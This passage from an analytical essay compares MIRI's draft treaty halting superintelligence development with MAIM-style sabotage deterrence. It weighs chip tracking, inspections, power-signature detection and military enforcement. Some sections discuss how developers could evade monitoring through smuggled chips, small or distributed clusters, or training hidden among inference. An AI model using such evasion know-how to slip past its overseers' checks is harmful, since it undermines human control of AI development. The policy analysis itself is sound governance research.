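These objections are to a *voluntary* moratorium, which is not what MIRI proposes. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, insists on monitoring and strict enforcement because some governments might not believe in the danger. MIRI's draft agreement provides for inspections, sanctions and, if those fail, disruption of the offending project. The objection that a moratorium would lack force therefore does not apply to it, and the objection about verification depends on whether the inspections would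 work. Both objections apply more to PauseAI, which urges individual countries to pause right now. But PauseAI also says that nobody can expect them to keep this up for long while others continue, which is why it wants a treaty.

The point about militaries is harder to answer, because governments have to want an enforced halt before they can create one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine this kind of problem with a simple payoff table, in which the numbers only rank the outcomes for one state from worst (0) to best.

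| Outcome | As advocates of racing see it | After Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 |
| The state races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both sides race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, a state does better to race whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, roughly the situation Hendrycks and colleagues expect a moratorium to face. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower two of the numbers because, they argue, racing makes disasters more likely and the winner may not end up dominating anyone. A state then gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, although it still does better to race if the rival does. Under those payoffs, a treaty mainly has to reassure each side that the other will hold back. MIRI's bleaker view, that superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who builds it, would make agreement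 easier still because neither side would gain by building it first.

But this works only if leaders believe it. A general who expects to control the system will focus on the first column. AI also attracts militaries well before superintelligence, because a model that is good at hacking is useful to an army now, and the draft agreement would stop general models from getting better at it. This objection to an enforced halt is a serious one. It also applies to MAIM, under which states would have to forgo a recursion that their militaries might badly want. MAIM relies on fear of sabotage to restrain them. A coalition could use similar threats against outsiders, but the coalition would first need the consent of the two countries with the most to give up.

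### Political will

That consent was missing when MIRI wrote the draft. Scher and colleagues judged that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt, but they expected this to change if leaders came to understand the risk. Public support was stronger, with tens of thousands of people signing a statement in late 2025 that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe and the public strongly backed it. PauseAI cites polls in which 64 to 69 percent of Americans favored a pause.

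By late 2026 more people in power were calling for restraint, but mostly for something milder than a halt. In September, world leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination. Aguirre (2026), responding in *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the calls but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would let the government block risky training. It would also require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general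 pause, whereas MIRI is prepared to wait for decades. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called even Amodei's milder plan "regulatory capture".

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that comes much closer to what pause advocates want. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, but it has not become law. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI as a priority for the next Congress, according to the magazine Reason. That ban would put something close to Hendrycks's red line into American law, but on its own it would let the race continue below that line.

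## Can either arrangement be verified and enforced?

A state that relies on MAIM has to know what its rival's AIs are doing. From outside, a datacenter where thousands of AIs do research on their own probably looks much like one that answers customers' questions. It can hold the same chips and draw similar power, and much of its work is inference. Inference is harder to check than training, as Scher and colleagues point out, and a state would have to check it to detect an intelligence recursion, which is MAIM's red line. A halt mainly requires checking training, at least while existing models are too weak to do much AI research.

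Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect verification to begin with espionage. They write that a spy needs only an undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone to watch the AI projects at most companies. An engineer's messages could reveal a recursion that satellites would not detect. But this method works only while companies remain easy to hack.

Governments would have to detect more to enforce a halt than to deter rivals by sabotage. They would have to locate chips, recognize large training runs and discover banned research in every country, perhaps for decades. Unlike chips and large training runs, research may leave no physical traces.

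### The circularity objection

MAIM's proponents want states to supplement spying with inspections, which would show which datacenters merely run consumer services. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of a maiming attack gives states leverage to demand these inspections. In his April 2025 essay for MIRI, Abecassis calls this circular because the threat is credible only if a state can already see when its rival crosses a red line, which requires the inspections.

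Abecassis thinks the solution is to threaten something else, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI. He says this seems unprecedented, and that states have reason to resist such blackmail. Anyone who obtained inspections by coercion would have to examine the results with great care. Such threats would also move MAIM from deterrence by denial toward deterrence by punishment.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose avoiding the circle by starting with deterrence through espionage and sabotage, which need nobody's permission, and adding verification later. They call MAIM's tools "the scaffolding for legitimately enforceable agreements". They argue that governments will not rush to accept inspectors without a strong reason, and that the fear of sabotage provides one.

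This answers the logical objection. A state with suggestive evidence from its spies can threaten an attack, which gives a rival that is not running a recursion a reason to open its datacenters to inspectors rather than lose them to a mistaken attack. A refusal would also be evidence of a recursion, but only weak evidence, because governments keep foreign inspectors out for many reasons.

The first threats would rest on the weakest evidence, so a mistaken attack is most likely before inspections begin. Spying may also get harder in the meantime, since a company that fears sabotage will probably improve its security. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* includes a guess of around a year to set up a first set of technical measures for inspections. If a recursion takes "months to years", as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, it could be over by then. For inspections to be ready in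 time, states would have to start making threats, and bargaining over them, well before anyone approached a recursion.

### Inspections by AI

Human inspectors may learn or leak secrets unrelated to compliance, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AIs inspect datacenters instead. An AI would read a datacenter's code and commands and might report only whether the facility was creating a destabilizing model. They call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible. AI inspection suits MAIM well because reading the commands is probably the surest way to tell whether a datacenter is running an intelligence recursion, in which AIs develop better AIs, or an ordinary service such as customer support.

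Both governments would have to trust the AI inspector. China might suspect an American AI of leaking secrets, and the United States might suspect a Chinese one of ignoring violations. The two countries could build the AI together, but nobody can yet examine a model's weights and confirm what it will do. The host could also show the AI only some of the datacenter's work, so it would need separate proof that the records were complete.

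Advocates of a halt are interested in something similar. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how states that distrust each other could check that nobody is doing banned research. According to MIRI's summary, the paper covers more than 20 options and highlights automated reviews that alert a person only when necessary.

### Finding and watching the chips

The MIRI draft agreement would require any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be in a declared facility. Countries would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them if necessary and register their chips. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

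The limit of 16 is tied to the cap on training. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, which makes an illegal run on them impractical. They also estimate that larger clusters would finish sooner but be easier to find.

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How hard it is to find | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|---|
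| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably easy | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Quite difficult below this size | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Likely to be challenging | Year 2 |

Large clusters are easier to detect than small ones, largely because they use more electricity. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts even before cooling, and satellite images can show the power lines that supply such a site. A cluster of 16 draws only about 11 kilowatts. To find small clusters, governments would rely on mandatory reporting, sales records, informers and sting operations against smugglers. Sales records would miss smuggled chips, and Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

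New chips are easier to track. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine essential for producing them. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared facility. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. China's growing chip industry makes the supply chain less concentrated, but China would be a party to the agreement.

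Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to know where every advanced AI chip is, mainly to keep chips from terrorists and rogue states. They suggest licenses for each sale, visits by enforcement officers and chips that can report their location. The resulting records of where chips are would also help enforce a halt.

The draft provides for inspectors and tamper-proof cameras at declared facilities, and for measurements of their power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what their chips were doing, and the coalition's technical staff could rerun some of the work to check. If the staff could not be sure that a facility was following the rules, its chips would have to stay off.

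The draft also allows challenge inspections of suspected secret sites, up to 20 a year in any one country, with access due within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to approve each one, so either the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. A veto would arouse suspicion, and each country would also gather its own intelligence, which the other would promise not to obstruct. Verification between the two countries that matter most would therefore depend partly on spying, as it does under MAIM.

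### Watching researchers

Banned research is harder to find than chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Whistleblowers would have legal protection, and member states would offer asylum to them and their families.

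Large secret projects involve many people, any of whom might report them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers using ordinary computers to explore an alternative to today's methods would be much harder to catch.

### When training gets cheaper

Suppose that an AI capability takes 10²⁴ FLOP to reach today, and that the requirement keeps falling threefold each year. After *t* years, it takes

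10²⁴ / 3*ᵗ* FLOP.

The training compute needed to reach the capability level of the draft's ban falls to 10²² FLOP in about 4.2 years. Nobody would then have to approve or monitor the training, and sixteen H100s would complete it in about a week instead of two years.

Governments could respond by lowering the limits, but they would have to find smaller and smaller clusters. Eventually they would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. The draft restricts research to avoid this.

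The restrictions would have to work very well to support a long halt. If they slowed progress from threefold a year to 1.5-fold, the same hundredfold fall would take about 11 years. Delaying it for 30 years would require keeping progress below about 17 percent a year. *Is a pause enforceable?*, which announces the enforcement survey *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), raises the possibility that every policy has a breakdown point, where training runs become too small to police.

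MAIM has the same problem, and its proponents do not propose to restrict research in general. If a project that needs 10,000 chips today needs only 100 in 4.2 years, it could move from a datacenter that intelligence services can probably find to one they might miss. This would matter less for the leading projects, whose developers would probably spend the savings on stronger AI. A recursion with thousands of AI researchers would also still need a lot of hardware. But more states and companies could reach today's frontier unnoticed, and rivals would have more places to watch. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that inspections by AI could help in the far future, when development needs less computation and is less centralized. The standoff they propose is meant to be temporary, so it may end before the problem becomes severe.

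### Training spread over many sites

Developers may also learn to train models across many smaller linked sites instead of in one large datacenter. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that this could make training harder to detect and shut down. That would weaken either regime, because a saboteur would have to attack many sites and an inspector would have to find them.

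MIRI's April 2026 post *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* finds that a gap in the draft's definition of a cluster made this kind of evasion more feasible. MIRI added a limit on memory to the existing limit on computing speed, which would make a hidden network more expensive and easier to detect. The post concludes that this change, together with whistleblowers, challenge inspections and the initial search for chips, would make such a network highly unlikely to stay secret.

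That conclusion depends partly on a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments to untested scales. It also assumes that challenge inspections would take place, which either superpower could block on its own territory. Rahman's full study, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), finds that the cost of evasion would be unappealing but not prohibitive for a sufficiently motivated developer. Limits on cluster size would therefore not be enough without the other checks.

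### Enforcement by force

Under the draft agreement, a country accused of a violation would have five days to explain itself. The Executive Council could then order more monitoring, require the country to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, member states could take "Protective Actions", such as cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. Scher and colleagues say this deterrence is "core to the effectiveness of the agreement".

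Members could also use force against countries outside the agreement. A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters, and other countries could still attack it if it pursued superintelligence. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons program despite sanctions.

Both camps rely on coercion, but parties to the draft agreement would have accepted the rule in advance and promised not to retaliate against measured enforcement. This should make an attack easier to justify and less likely to start a war. However, countries that never joined would have made no such commitments, and a nuclear-armed member might break its promise once missiles hit its datacenters.

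The draft also sets its triggers earlier. An undeclared cluster or an unapproved training run is a violation, even if the AI is far from a recursion. Governments can detect such violations more reliably and have time to try sanctions first. But they might have to threaten war over a building full of chips that has not yet produced anything dangerous. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a great power would fight over harmless-looking activity, and their doubt applies at least as strongly here as it does to MAIM.

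Earlier triggers are meant to lengthen the breakout time, the time a state would need to build a dangerous system after it starts breaking the rules. Under MAIM this time would be short, as Abecassis warns, because a state just below the red line already has frontier models, working datacenters and highly automated research.

A halt would keep AI further from danger, but the draft would leave the chips in place. A country that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could pass the training cap in three hours and perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days. To get close to superintelligence, it would also need better methods, and how long those took would depend on how far AI had advanced when the halt began. Scher and colleagues say that if governments dismantled the chips and their supply chain, breakout might take a decade or more. They are not convinced that the extra time would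 be worth the loss of useful AI.

MAIM's escalation risks return, especially between the superpowers. Any member could take Protective Actions if it had credible evidence that another state was pursuing superintelligence or was about to. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but either superpower could block a finding against itself. An attack by one superpower on the other would look a lot like a maiming attack, with one government acting on its own judgment against a nuclear-armed rival.

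Inspections should at least make mistakes less common than under MAIM. The register of chips would also make sabotage more effective, because an attacker would know where most of the hardware was, though it would not help against a secret site. A government that believed any superintelligence would kill everyone might accept a greater risk of war than one that only feared losing its position.

Both camps mention remote shutdown, which would be less dangerous than a missile strike. Hendrycks and colleagues list joint off-switches among the measures that could make MAIM more stable. Scher and colleagues suggest that American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently disable the other's clusters. Either version would require a state to give its main rival power over its own datacenters.

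### Verification technology in 2026

In 2025, Scher and colleagues said verification research was at an early stage. They cited an estimate that developers would need two to five years to build on-chip controls that could withstand a state cheating in secret. Much of the work in 2026 is instead on inferring what chips are doing from their electricity use.

Large training runs usually repeat the same steps on many chips at once, which gives their power use a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a meter outside the chips can detect this rhythm even when an operator hides the training among declared inference. On long runs, the test caught most violations within a day, and it worked against many kinds of disguise. The result applies to synchronous training, in which the chips work in step. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November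 2026) uses the current supplied to the chip, measured on an Nvidia H200. According to MIRI, Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari have developed a classifier that recognizes training from a chip's memory use and power consumption.

Other researchers want to check what operators declare. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that records a digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a datacenter. The device would not show auditors the data, but they could later ask the owner to produce it and check it against the fingerprint. In a separate paper, Cankaya shows that an auditor who knows the details of an operator's setup can reproduce a model's outputs exactly, without identical hardware. Together, these methods could help show that a datacenter did the work its owner declared.

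They would not show whether that work was allowed, a question Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues set aside. The recent progress therefore helps a halt more than it helps MAIM. A power meter that distinguishes training from inference can help enforce a training cap, but it cannot show whether inference is serving customers or running a recursion. A halt faces this problem too. In a talk on the treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledges that benign AI activity is hard to distinguish from dangerous activity.

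Many of these methods also require a government to let a rival's equipment into its datacenters. *How to Catch a GPU* assesses whether enforcement is technically feasible, and leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests governments might have sturdier controls on the chips themselves after two years of work. But it warns that "all bets are off" if an agreement starts during an intelligence explosion.
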